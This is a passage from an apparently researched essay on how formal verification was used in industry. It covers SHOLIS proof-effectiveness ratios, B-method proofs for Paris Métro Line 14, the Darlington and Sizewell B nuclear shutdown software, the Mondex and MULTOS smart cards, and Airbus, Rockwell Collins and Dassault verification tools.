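The phases also ran one after another, so each had different faults left to find. Z proof was the first verification phase on the project, though the development team and a separate verification team had already reviewed the specification. Most of the code proof began after much of the unit testing was complete, so it had fewer faults left to find. The authors sampled a few faults from unit testing and confirmed that the faulty code produced unprovable verification conditions. If code proof had come first and caught half of the unit-test faults, its ratio would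 have risen to nearly 3. This estimate is generous because it leaves out the extra time engineers would have spent investigating the failed proofs.

The nearest thing to a control group was the verification team, which analysed the same specification while the provers worked and wrote about 300 pages of system tests from it. With a similar amount of effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. This is good evidence that proving makes people read a specification more closely. But the test writers had not yet run any tests, so these figures don't compare proof with testing. System validation later found about 70 faults.

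Close reading also explains some of the faults credited to Z proof. In ten of the 32 listed cases, those with wrong behaviour or a value left open, the calculated precondition was correct, and the engineer noticed the fault while trying to understand the formula well enough to prove something about it. King and colleagues count this as a benefit of proof, because other careful readers had missed these faults. That seems fair, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because excluding a similar share of all the Z-proof faults would lower the ratio from 6.4 to 4.4, still well above the ratio for every kind of testing.

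The effort of writing the specification matters more. The figures include the time spent stating the properties and writing the 20,000 lines of annotations, but not the time spent writing the Z, because Praxis, unlike most companies, would have written it anyway. If the whole specification phase is counted as part of Z proof, the ratio for Z proof drops from 6.4 to 2.1, slightly below system validation. This overstates the effort proof adds, since every project needs some kind of specification, but a company that starts from informal English should not expect a ratio of 6.4.

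The team also did not compare how serious the faults were. King and colleagues suggest repair effort as a possible measure, and faults found by Z proof took little effort to repair. They argue that this was because the faults were found early, when only the specification needed correcting. An "and" in place of an "or" takes seconds to fix in a specification, but it can completely change what the system does.

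Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, questioned the measure itself, because users want a reliable system and the number of faults removed is weak evidence of reliability. Littlewood (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, cited data that Ed Adams collected at IBM in the early 1980s. Of the faults found in operation, 30 per cent were so rare that each would occur no more than once in 5,000 years of use, so removing many of them would barely improve reliability.

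The objection applies most directly to code proof, which on SHOLIS typically found overflows that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances. But the team had to switch off the checks that an Ada compiler normally adds to detect overflow while the program runs, because SHOLIS was too slow with them. This was safe only if overflow was impossible, which tests could not have established, so counting faults undervalues these proofs.

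Staffing is the remaining difficulty. Four engineers did all the proofs. All were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had used formal methods for several years, although only one already knew SPARK's proof tools. Chapman maintained that the work needed only the qualifications expected of any engineer in a safety-critical field, but King and colleagues thought that Z required significant experience for the proofs to make commercial sense. Engineers at Airbus trained for a week, but they proved small functions and did not specify a whole system.

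### Where the proofs stopped

The team could specify and prove the middle of the program completely, but not the top or the bottom.

The scheduler, at the top of the call hierarchy, called everything else, so its postcondition had to combine the effects of all the system's functions. One procedure in the middle of the hierarchy had a postcondition of 315 lines, and the scheduler's would have been at least ten times as long. Replacing a group of variables with a single abstract one would have shortened it, but SPARK's proof tools could not yet do this. The team therefore proved only selected properties at this level, such as the safety invariants. This partial proof was still worthwhile, because it exposed the bug that a developer reproduced by pressing a few buttons.

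At its lowest level, the program used device drivers that had no formal specification. The engineers represented a driver's output as f(x), where x was the state and f an unknown function. This let them state exactly which properties of the driver they relied on, but it proved nothing about the driver.

Some problems arose below the source code, in the compiler. The team found one bug in the compiler's optimizer and turned the optimizer off. The compiler also once allocated memory while the program ran, which Ada permits but SPARK's designers had tried to exclude. An engineer who could read object code wrote a script to search for calls that allocated memory. Timing needed separate analysis, backed by tests, and timing requirements sometimes conflicted with proof. For example, functions that return a whole new data structure are convenient to prove, but copying the structures took too much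 time and memory.

King and colleagues attributed part of their success to a simple design, with one process on one processor. They did not believe they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. They also had no evidence yet on the cost of keeping the proofs up to date as the program changed.

### Later comparisons

Few later projects measured the same thing. Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions*, wrote that there were still very few side-by-side comparisons of traditional and formal verification. Their own trial at General Electric used seven requirements for a monitor that keeps a drone inside a permitted area. The formal route took 19 hours and the traditional one 25. Before test writing, the formal route had taken 18 hours and the traditional one 5. The formal route was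 faster overall because a tool generated 30 test cases in under a minute, while an engineer needed 20 hours to write them. The trial is therefore evidence for generating tests automatically from formal requirements, and it included no program proof.

A trial for the United States Air Force came closer to a controlled experiment, though it used model checking, which automatically explores every reachable state of a design model. The software design being checked compared readings from triplicate sensors on an unmanned aircraft and decided which to trust after a failure. A Lockheed team tested the design, and a team from the avionics company Rockwell Collins model-checked it against the same requirements. Storm's *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* (2009) reported that the model-checking team found 12 errors with 40 per cent of the total effort, while the testing team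 found none with the other 60 per cent. Cofer, Whalen and Miller, who worked on the model-checking tools, also wrote that model checking took a third less time than testing.

The trial's result, 12 errors found by model checking and none by testing, overstates the advantage of model checking. Storm's breakdown shows that one of the errors was redundant, three concerned requirements that the demonstration system did not implement, and two led to changes in the requirements. None of the other six was severe enough to affect the safety of flight. The trial's testing was not comprehensive, and Storm thought a comprehensive test programme would probably have found three of those six. The effort figures are also uncertain, because the two teams' hours covered different tasks and another published account says the testers spent less time than the model-checking team.

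Even so, the errors were of a kind that testers find hard to provoke, such as intermittent failures or two sensors failing almost at once. Like the Z proofs on SHOLIS, the model checkers checked a design before anyone relied on the finished code. Both projects are stronger evidence for formal analysis early in development than for code proof.

SHOLIS was also old by the time engineers debated its figures in 2016. Ladkin (2016), a safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, pointed out in the same discussion as Littlewood that formal techniques had improved since. Chapman (2016) agreed and recalled waiting overnight or whole weekends for the prover in 1996, on a computer he thought the whole company shared. By 2016 a computer could repeat all the proofs in a few minutes. This would lower the cost of code proof, but most of that cost was probably engineers' time, which faster computers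 reduce only in part.

The project usually cited for that progress is iFACTS, which predicts aircraft paths and warns British air-traffic controllers of possible conflicts. Praxis's successor, Altran UK, built it, and it entered full service in December 2011. According to Chapman's *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, its SPARK and Ada code had 250,000 lines of declarations and statements, about nine times as many as SHOLIS. The tools generated 152,927 verification conditions and proved 98.76 per cent of them automatically. Engineers supplied extra lemmas for another 1,701 and reviewed the last 200 by hand. Programmers had to finish proving their own code before adding it to the shared version, and a computer could rerun the entire proof in under 15 minutes.

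But these proofs covered only run-time errors. Such proofs were also the easier kind on SHOLIS, so the fairer comparison is the improvement from 84 to 98.76 per cent, which doesn't cover functional proofs. iFACTS had a Z specification of more than 4,000 pages, but the team did not prove that the code met it. Chapman also doesn't give the number of faults that each phase found, so iFACTS provides no test of the ratios from SHOLIS.

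King and colleagues were struck by how much more efficient system validation was than unit testing, and they reported that Praxis had since changed its testing strategy. In a 2020 exchange on the system-safety mailing list, Ladkin wrote that Altran did not unit-test every module it modified on iFACTS and relied on a daily run of the prover. Another contributor objected that the verification tools might contain errors. Martyn Thomas (2020) replied that unit tests are useful because they catch faults that would be more expensive to fix later, but he had heard that in SPARK projects any affordable amount of unit testing finds hardly any faults. He called leaving out unit tests an engineering judgement, and said that some units might still deserve extensive tests.

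Altran cut back functional code proof as well. *Proof and Test with Rich SPARK 2014 Contracts* (Wilson, 2019) describes the company's earlier SPARK work as usually limited to proving the absence of run-time errors. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues, 2018) confirms that this was Altran's default even for the most critical software, with full functional proof optional. In Altran's newest method, engineers still wrote postconditions but checked them at run time on large numbers of randomly generated tests, so nobody had to calculate the expected answers by hand.

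## How did rail, nuclear and smart-card projects use proof in the same years?

By the time Altran cut back its functional proofs, French railway suppliers were routinely proving whole safety-critical programs against their specifications. Their best-known example is the control software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998. The proved part was 86,000 lines of code, nearly three times as much as Airbus proved on the A380. Nuclear engineers in Canada and Britain, by contrast, had to analyse shutdown software that was already written, and in Canada the work cost more than expected.

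### Line 14 and the B method

The suppliers used the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial created. Their customer RATP, the Paris public transport operator, promoted and supported the method.

RATP already had some experience of proof from SACEM, a signalling system for the RER Line A commuter trains. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) reports that SACEM went into service in 1989 with 21,000 lines of code, and that engineers formally specified and verified 63 per cent of them. Validating the whole system took about 100 person-years. The signalling engineers were not familiar with B, so the team had to write them a French description of the specification by hand.

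At Airbus, a programmer wrote a C function and an engineer then tried to prove it correct. In B, engineers prove the program while they build it, through a series of steps called refinement. They start with an abstract model that uses sets and logic to describe what the software must do. They then replace it with increasingly detailed versions, and prove at each step that the new version does only what the previous one allowed.

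Suppose the software has to record which of 100 blocks of track have trains in them. The abstract model can hold this as a set, `occupied`. When a train enters block b, the model adds b to the set:

```
occupied := occupied ∪ {b}
```

In the refinement, an array of 100 true-or-false values replaces the set, and the same operation becomes:

```
busy(b) := TRUE
```

The engineer also links the two versions with an invariant that block x is in `occupied` exactly when `busy(x)` is true. B's tools then generate a proof obligation, B's name for a verification condition, which requires that if the invariant holds before both operations, it also holds after them. The invariant still holds for block b, because b is now in the set and `busy(b)` is true. It holds for every other block because neither the block's membership in the set nor its array entry has changed. If the engineer had typed `busy(b+1)`,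 the proof would fail, because a previously empty block b would be in the set but not marked in the array.

The abstract model also includes safety invariants, such as "the doors are open only if the train is stationary", and every operation must preserve them. A refinement may settle a choice the model left open, for example by always taking the lowest-numbered free platform where the model allowed any free one. It must not add behaviour the model ruled out, so the safety properties carry over from one version to the next. The last version uses a restricted form of B with no sets or quantifiers (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*). A translator can turn this into Ada almost directly.

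Woodcock and colleagues reproduce Abrial's figures for Line 14 and for a later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| In service | 1998 | 2007 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Effort on the remaining proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

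These figures cover only the safety-critical software, about a third of each system. Engineers ran no unit tests on either project and relied on tests of larger parts, all of which passed. Like Airbus, both projects replaced unit tests with proofs. Woodcock and colleagues say that this reduced costs significantly, but they give no amount.

The effort in the last row looks remarkably small, and it may have been calculated from a standard rate rather than measured, since both columns work out at about 315 interactive proofs per person-month, or 15 per working day. The figure also leaves out the time engineers spent writing the models and choosing invariants that the prover could handle. Mentre (2014), in the mailing-list discussion *Scalability of Formal Methods*, describes the people who did the interactive proofs as skilled engineers, either in-house or from companies that specialise in such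 proofs. Airbus had wanted to avoid depending on such specialists.

*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that no bugs appeared in testing or in service after the proofs were complete. The claim comes from ClearSy, which makes the B tool Atelier B. Outsiders would probably have heard about a dangerous fault on a line carrying 350,000 passengers a day, but not necessarily about a minor one. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), also from ClearSy, adds that the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. So its requirements must have been stable as well as correct. The NLR team in the Netherlands did not have that advantage with its avionics module.

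Even a complete proof in B depends on facts about the railway. For the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico, Siemens proved the control software correct under assumptions about the track layout, and then had to check that the real track satisfied them. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, report that the tool Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 of these assumptions. They used another tool, ProB, to check the track data instead.

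### How far B spread

Siemens adapted the Line 14 product for many other metros, including Line 4 in Paris. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes Siemens's work with B on New York's Canarsie line. Leuschel writes that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom train-control product whose code comes from B. In 2022 ClearSy's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* claimed that B guaranteed emergency braking on more than 30 per cent of the world's automatic metros.

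The programs also grew. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) mentions a train controller with 300,000 lines of Ada and 160,000 proof obligations. It calls proof a substantial part of the development cost, even though proof was already mostly automatic.

Reuse probably made that cost much easier to bear. Siemens and Alstom each adapted a product from one metro to the next, so they could reuse models and spread the cost of the proofs over many customers. Airbus usually developed flight-control software almost from scratch for a new aircraft. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, also helped because it recommends formal methods at the two highest safety levels, whereas DO-178B mentioned them only as an alternative that applicants had to justify. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) credits the success of B with getting formal methods into EN 50128.

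### Darlington

The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has two independent systems for shutting down each reactor in an emergency. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Darlington was the first station in Canada to leave the decision to shut down a reactor to software alone. The programs for the two systems together had about 20,000 lines of Fortran and Pascal and 6,000 of assembler.

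In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to using computers. By 1987 the regulator had lost confidence in the software and hired David Parnas, whose work on requirements tables Lockheed would later build on. Parnas recommended restructuring the code so that other people could review it. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which drew on interviews with both sides, reports that Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that rewriting it might introduce new errors. In 1989 the two sides agreed to check the existing code mathematically instead.

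In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Asmis, who had directed the regulator's safety evaluation division, explains why tests were not enough. If a reactor containment building survives a test at 1.15 times its design load, engineers can expect it to survive every lower load. But software may give the right answer for two almost identical inputs and the wrong one for an input between them, as the mistyped limiter did.

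Three teams did the work. One turned the existing requirements into tables, with help from reactor experts. Another worked out from the code what each routine did and wrote that as a table. A third compared the two sets of tables.

Take a routine that averages two readings:

```
total = a + b;
mean = total / 2;
if (mean > limit) trip = 1; else trip = 0;
```

The table for this code has two rows. If (a + b)/2 is greater than the limit, `trip` is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The table omits the intermediate variables `total` and `mean`, so it relates the output directly to the inputs. If the requirements table specifies a shutdown when the average is at or above the limit, the third team finds that the two tables differ when the average equals the limit, and has to decide whether the difference matters.

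Separate teams wrote the two sets of tables, so a programmer's misreading did not automatically pass into the specification, as it could have with the register function that Aérospatiale proved in 1999. But the analysts did nearly everything by hand, using Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, who worked on the comparison, showed a routine with 34 executable lines whose tables would fill about 21 pages. Kelly and many colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. Ontario Hydro hired the consultant Alan Wassyng for six weeks, but he stayed for nearly ten months.

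Craigen and colleagues put the effort at 35 person-years. The shutdown computers cost about C$16 million including hardware, and verification accounted for a quarter of that, or C$4 million. Kelly puts the proofs at more than $18 million. He got this figure by multiplying 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, which looks like 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The survey's figure of C$4 million is more believable because it agrees with the 35 person-years and because no more than 25 to 30 people worked on the verification at any one time.

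The delay cost much more than either figure. Craigen and colleagues estimate that problems with the shutdown software held up the licence by at least two or three months, and each month cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest, for a total of at least C$40 million to C$60 million. The company had expected the change to computers to save it C$1 million. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings were also delaying the station, so the software may not account for the full cost.

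The people involved disagreed about what they got for the money. Parnas said the review had found a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and the software's developer maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem. Kelly thought the exercise had not increased safety, and he complained that it ignored the compiler and timing, which a comparison of source code with requirements does leave out.

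In February 1990 the regulator licensed the station for full power, but it called the software "unsuitable in the longer term" and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, explain that the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. The regulator feared that even a small change would mean repeating the whole verification.

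### The Darlington redesign

During the 1990s Ontario Hydro rewrote the shutdown software, this time with verification in mind. Engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start, so they could check the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. Each comparison was much smaller than the one in 1989, which went directly from code to requirements.

They also adopted coding rules that made proof easier. Each module had to read all its inputs first, then calculate, then set its outputs. Without this rule, a module that read a timer twice might get two different values, and a proof would have to cover every way the timer could change in between.

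Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, report that the engineers used PVS, an automated theorem prover, to verify about 70 per cent of the design's more than 200 blocks. They handled the rest, which involved things like timing, with careful arguments on paper. Custom tools could rerun the PVS proofs overnight whenever a document changed, which solved the regulator's problem with maintenance.

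But the engineers also repeated by hand everything they had done with the tools, because nobody had shown that the tools were reliable enough for the regulator to depend on them alone. Airbus avoided this duplication because it could qualify Caveat under DO-178B. Lawford and Wassyng suggest using two different tools for the same proof, since both are unlikely to miss the same error. They also advise against promoting formal verification as a way to reduce testing, though they think it can make tests cheaper by generating them.

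### Sizewell B

Britain's Sizewell B reactor also had a computer-based protection system, but with a second one that did not use computers. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software being operated until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

Part of the evidence for the Sizewell B protection system was an analysis of its existing code with MALPAS, a British tool that analysts later used on the C-130J. Ward described the analysis in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (1993). He also cited work at Nuclear Electric on demonstrating that the program in the computers' memory chips was equivalent to the source code, which addressed the risk of a compiler error.

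British nuclear operators kept using this kind of independent analysis. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020) reports that the engineering company Atkins would use MALPAS to assess the protection software for the two reactors at Hinkley Point C. Atkins expected this to be the largest formal proof ever completed with the tool. The assessment had to take place before anyone loaded fuel into the reactors, so a slow analysis again risked delaying the station.

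### Smart cards

Companies that issued electronic money on smart cards had a commercial reason to pay for proof, because anyone who broke a card's security could forge money. National Westminster Bank and the company platform seven developed one such system, Mondex, in the 1990s. Platform seven decided to have it certified at E6, the strictest level of the ITSEC scheme for evaluating computer security. E6 required a proof that the design obeyed a formal security policy.

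The policy for Mondex was that no transaction creates money and that the system accounts for all of it. This is hard to guarantee because a card can lose power halfway through a payment, after the payer's card has deducted the money but before the other card has received it. Specialists from Logica wrote a 200-page proof by hand in Z, the notation that Praxis used for SHOLIS. They found a flaw in one of the minor protocols, and platform seven changed the design. Woodcock and colleagues mention that another small change would have made the proof much easier, but nobody wanted to pay for it because the implementation was already too far along. In 1999, Mondex became the first product certified to E6.

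Praxis worked to the same level on a system for MULTOS, an operating system that lets several applications share a smart card. The MULTOS certification authority issues the digital certificates that each card and application needs. Its software had to run without interruption and last for decades.

Chapman writes that coding the whole system in SPARK would have been impractical. About 30 per cent was in SPARK, 30 per cent in ordinary Ada, 30 per cent in C++, and the rest in C and SQL. The SPARK code was the core that enforced security, and it ran inside a tamper-proof environment. The C++ code ran the screens outside that environment. The system treated everything that came from the C++ code as untrustworthy and checked it, so an error on a screen could do only limited damage. However, some standard cryptographic routines were in C, so not all the sensitive code was in SPARK.

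The benefits that Chapman describes came from flow analysis rather than functional proof. SPARK's tools detect any variable that is used before it has been given a value. Such a variable might keep an alarm bell silent in an aircraft. The certification authority's program might send out the variable's contents, which could include a piece of a secret key that another part of the program had left in memory. The tools can also show that information stored in one variable never influences another, which is close to what a security engineer means by "no leak". Chapman points out that the research behind SPARK began in the late 1970s with this use in mind.

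### Building for proof or proving afterwards

The C-130J shows that code can be easy to prove long after it is written, if it is in a language like SPARK and comes with precise requirements tables. The original Darlington code had neither advantage. Writing the specification and code in a form suited to proof seems to matter most, and the timing of the proof much less.

The unsuccessful control-system project that Chapman describes is the clearest case of converting code to SPARK too late, since it waited until after testing. The system was at the highest safety level. The team drew its design in an object-oriented notation, and a tool generated the code from it. Progress was rapid at first. Much of the later trouble came from the tool's use of global data. A SPARK program normally hides data inside packages, so that the annotations on a high-level procedure can refer to a whole group of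 variables by one name. When all the data is global, those annotations have to list each variable that any lower-level procedure uses. The team saw the late changes to the code as "distortions" of its design. When Chapman wrote, the project was reconsidering its scope and requirements.

The conversion may not have caused all of that, since a system can fail to meet its requirements for many other reasons. The contrast between the two Darlington projects isn't a controlled experiment either. In 1989 the analysts were inventing their method as they went along, and a licence worth C$20 million a month couldn't be issued until they finished. The redesign team had better tools and the lessons of the first project. Lawford and Wassyng insist that no other formal method would have done better on the original code. Wassyng helped to develop the tabular method and had an interest in defending it,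 but Chapman, who had no such motive, reached much the same conclusion about SPARK.

Regulators' demands do not by themselves explain why proof was sometimes late and expensive. A regulator forced the issue at Darlington, while RATP and platform seven chose proof for themselves. But the Ministry of Defence also imposed proof on SHOLIS, and Praxis coped because the standard existed before the work began. At Darlington the regulator and the company had no agreed standard for judging software until after the code was complete. Once they had agreed on one, the regulator could approve the redesign by checking samples of the verification. Chapman's unsuccessful team had less excuse, because it chose SPARK specifically to satisfy its regulator and then wrote the program in something other than SPARK.

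## Which verification methods spread in aviation after 2000?

From 2001, Airbus moved three formal tools out of research and into the teams that developed its avionics software. One was Caveat, which proved that single C functions met their requirements. The others, aiT and Stackanalyzer, calculated only how long a program could take to run and how much stack memory it could need, and they required no written specification. The later record from Airbus, Dassault and the American avionics company Rockwell Collins mostly fits the explanation that methods spread when they were automatic and answered a narrow question, while proof of full functional behaviour stayed rare. Automation seems to have mattered more than narrowness, though it sometimes took tool developers years of work on one company's code.

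*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains why automatic verification involves trade-offs. By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide automatically and exactly, for every program, whether the program is correct. A sound tool must therefore rely on human help, handle only some programs, or raise false alarms. Program proof relies on human help, and model checking is limited to models small enough to explore. Abstract interpretation needs little help and works on very large programs, but it raises false alarms.

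### Abstract interpretation and its false alarms

Abstract interpretation over-approximates everything a program can do. In a simple version, the tool keeps only the lowest and highest value that each variable might have at each point in the program. Suppose a function divides by a number whose sign depends on a direction:

```
if (forward) d = 4;
else         d = -4;
rate = 100 / d;
```

The interval for d is [4, 4] in the first branch and [−4, −4] in the second. After the if-statement, the tool combines these into the smallest interval that contains both, [−4, 4]. This includes 0, so the tool warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is false, because d is always 4 or −4.

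The approximation errs only in this direction. If the else-branch set d to 8, the interval would be [4, 8], which includes values that d never takes, such as 5, but not 0. The tool would raise no alarm, and the division would be safe in every run.

A more precise abstraction can remove the false alarm. The tool could analyse the two branches separately until after the division, but it would then do that part of the work twice. Other abstractions record relations between variables. If x is between 0 and 10 and the program sets `y = x`, an analysis using only intervals concludes that x − y is between −10 and 10. A polyhedral abstraction records that x and y are equal, so the analysis finds that x − y is 0. Urban and Miné point out that polyhedra require much more computation than intervals.

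Loops need a further approximation. The counter in Airbus's confirmation block goes up by one on every tick while the input is on, so its interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. To avoid following every tick, the tool uses widening, which drops an upper limit that keeps rising. It then raises an alarm that the counter may overflow, a case that Caveat's proof of the block did not cover. An engineer can dismiss the alarm only by knowing that somebody restarts the computer before the counter overflows.

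### Astrée, aiT, Stackanalyzer and Fluctuat

A tool that raised one alarm per hundred lines would leave engineers with 5,000 alarms to investigate in a 500,000-line program, and any of them might be a real fault. Astrée, a French tool that checks C programs for run-time errors, became practical for Airbus's critical programs only after its developers specialised it for one family of them. According to Souyris and colleagues, these were control programs generated from diagrams in SCADE or its ancestor SAO, the language used for the logic sheet in the 1999 trial. On such programs Astrée raised almost no false alarms, and it analysed 500,000 lines quickly enough for an industrial project.

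Generated code probably made this much easier because it repeats the same patterns. Once the developers found an abstraction that suited one type of block, it would remove the false alarms wherever the generator had used that block. Astrée combines more than 40 abstractions, each for a particular aspect of embedded C code. By 2021, according to Urban and Miné, it could analyze programs of up to a few million lines with very few false alarms.

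Astrée covered far more code than the 30,000 lines that Airbus had verified with Caveat, and it could handle floating-point calculations. But it established much less about each line, because it checked only for run-time errors.

Both aiT and Stackanalyzer work on the compiled program. For its most critical programs, Airbus fixes the order of the tasks at design time, so engineers mainly need to know that each task finishes in its allotted time. aiT calculates an upper limit on a task's running time, using a model of the processor and its memory controller. This limit can be an overestimate, which is aiT's equivalent of a false alarm. If a task is allotted 10 milliseconds and never needs more than 8, but aiT's limit is 11, engineers may have to shorten the task unnecessarily. Stackanalyzer calculates a similar limit for the stack, the working memory that each task uses for function calls.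 Airbus also allots this memory in advance.

Fluctuat computes limits on how far rounding can move a result from the exact answer over a whole range of inputs, and helps engineers find the operations that cause the error. For example, a machine that kept only three decimal digits would store 1/3 as 0.333, then multiply it by 3 and get 0.999, an error of 0.001. Airbus engineers had previously analysed rounding by hand and run special tests on real hardware. Fluctuat also helps with program proof, because if it shows that the rounding errors are small enough, engineers can prove a function as though it calculated with exact numbers.

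These tools automated checks that projects already had to make. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* notes that the DO-178 guidance explicitly lists stack use, worst-case running time and run-time errors among the things to verify in code. AbsInt sells such tools, but its point explains why customers wanted them, since buyers did not first have to persuade anyone that these checks mattered.

Adoption was still uneven. Airbus qualified aiT and Stackanalyzer early and used them for certification credit. But Souyris and colleagues still listed Astrée in 2009 among the techniques being validated for future projects, and Brahmi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Fluctuat was only then moving to development teams. All four tools are automatic and narrow, so those qualities alone don't determine how quickly a company adopts a tool.

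### From theorem proving to model checking at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins began with a much more demanding method. Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, describes how the company used theorem proving on the AAMP5, a processor for avionics, in 1993 and 1994. The processor carries out each instruction, such as an addition, as a series of smaller steps called microcode. Engineers described both levels in PVS, the theorem prover also used in the Darlington redesign, and then proved an equation for each instruction:

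abs(microcode(m)) = instruction(abs(m))

Here m is the processor's complete internal state, and abs extracts the part that a programmer can see. On the left, the processor runs the microcode, and abs then extracts the visible part of the result. On the right, the instruction acts directly on the visible part of m. If the two sides agree for every m, the microcode does what the manual specifies.

Writing the specification exposed two errors in the microcode. The company had also planted two subtle errors as a test, and the provers found both. But the project proved only 11 of the processor's 209 instructions, and each took 308 hours. NASA, which had paid for outside help, wanted to know how much of that time had gone into learning, so the company repeated the exercise on a simpler design, the AAMP-FV. This time it proved 57 instructions at about 38 hours each.

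Miller concludes that costs fall rapidly with experience, but the published hours suggest a smaller improvement in the proofs themselves. The AAMP5 specifications took 2,274 hours and covered many more instructions than the 11 proved, so they account for about 207 of the 308 hours per proved instruction. The proofs took about 73. On the AAMP-FV, the specifications took 268 hours, or about 5 per proved instruction, which leaves roughly 33 for the proofs and everything else. So proving became perhaps twice as fast, on a processor that its designers had made easier to verify and that the company never manufactured. Much of the remaining reduction came from the designers writing the specifications themselves, since no PVS expert had to learn the processor first.

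The company reserved theorem proving for problems that justified the expense, such as verifying the AAMP7G, a processor that keeps programs in separate partitions so that one can't affect another. Reviewers from the US National Security Agency compared the formal model with the microcode line by line, and officials reran the proof on their own copy of the prover. In 2005 the processor was certified to handle unclassified and top-secret data at the same time, and the company later used it in several security products.

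For most other work, Rockwell Collins turned to model checking. With the University of Minnesota, it wrote software that translated engineers' design diagrams into the input language of the NuSMV model checker. An early project checked the logic that decides which modes of a flight control system are active. That logic had 36 modes and 488 transitions between them. The project found 26 errors, 17 with the model checker. The system's engineers thought that tests and inspections would probably have missed one of those 17 and might have missed another 13.

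### The display window manager

The company's main success was the window manager of the ADGS-2100, a cockpit display system for airliners. The window manager controls which information appears on which panel. When a panel or a data source fails, it has to move the most critical information to where the pilots can still see it.

A much smaller version shows how a model checker deals with this. Suppose there are two panels, the flight data starts on the left one, and the designer writes a single rule:

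```
if (left panel has failed) place = right;
```

The property to check is that the data is on a working panel whenever at least one panel works. Each panel either works or doesn't, and the data is on the left or the right, so there are eight states. The model checker starts with both panels working, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats this until it finds no new states. It checks the property in each state it reaches.

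The property fails in one of them, and the model checker prints the steps that lead to the failure. The left panel fails and the data moves to the right panel. The left panel then recovers and the right panel fails, but the data stays on the right panel because the designer forgot a rule for moving it back. A tester who switched off one panel per test, starting afresh each time, would have seen the correct result in both tests.

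The real window manager had 16,117 basic blocks in its design diagrams. The engineers could analyse its five main components separately, but the largest had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. Listing them at a billion per second would take far longer than the age of the universe. NuSMV avoids listing them individually by using formulas to describe sets of states. In the small example, the formula for "the left panel has failed" describes four of the eight states.

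The team checked 563 properties and found and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design. Miller does not give their severity or estimate how many would have survived testing. Finding them in the design was still useful because nobody had to trace them back from a failed test of the finished system.

This case fits only half of the hypothesis, because the method was automatic but the 563 properties about what the displays must show go well beyond a narrow question such as stack use. Miller attributes its success mostly to practical factors. At first each translation needed a lot of manual work, and the engineers who built the window manager began to use the tool once translation took only minutes. By the end they wrote their own properties, worked through the counterexamples and repeated the checks after every design change. Engineers needed only a couple of days of training, with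 some continuing help.

Miller also advises tool builders to accept the notations that companies already use. A company will change its design tool only for a compelling reason, because hundreds of engineers may have trained in it and the certification authorities may have accepted the process around it. Rockwell Collins's engineers already drew their designs in Simulink, a commercial tool, and generated code from them. At Airbus, by contrast, designers had to learn Caveat's language before anyone could prove their functions.

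Model checking had limits too. The window manager used only true-or-false values and short lists of options, which suit NuSMV. A later project for the US Air Force tried to verify software that combines an unmanned aircraft's control commands by repeatedly calculating with a table of 18 floating-point numbers. The team had to replace these with whole numbers of limited precision. Checking the resulting model revealed five design errors, but the model was no longer an exact copy of the software, so passing a check did not guarantee that the software was correct. Even where model checking worked well, people had to interpret the results. When the French aerospace laboratory Onera tried it on SCADE designs, Wiels and colleagues found that understanding the counterexamples took a lot of time, and built a tool to extract the relevant parts.

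### Dassault's 350 properties

Dassault attempted something closer to a proof of a whole program. Around 2003 it set out to prove 350 safety properties of a hand-written module with more than 70,000 lines of C. The module detected faulty sensors and combined their readings into about 70 values, each with five properties to prove. Ledinot and Pariente give an unusually frank account of what went wrong in *Formal Verification of Hand-Coded Software* (2006).

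Dassault started with Caveat. After considerable training, one software engineer spent nearly six months proving four properties of a 3,000-line sample that contained no aliasing. The full module used aliases extensively, and Caveat could not handle them efficiently at the time. In 2004 Dassault switched to Caduceus, a new tool from a laboratory at Université Paris-Sud.

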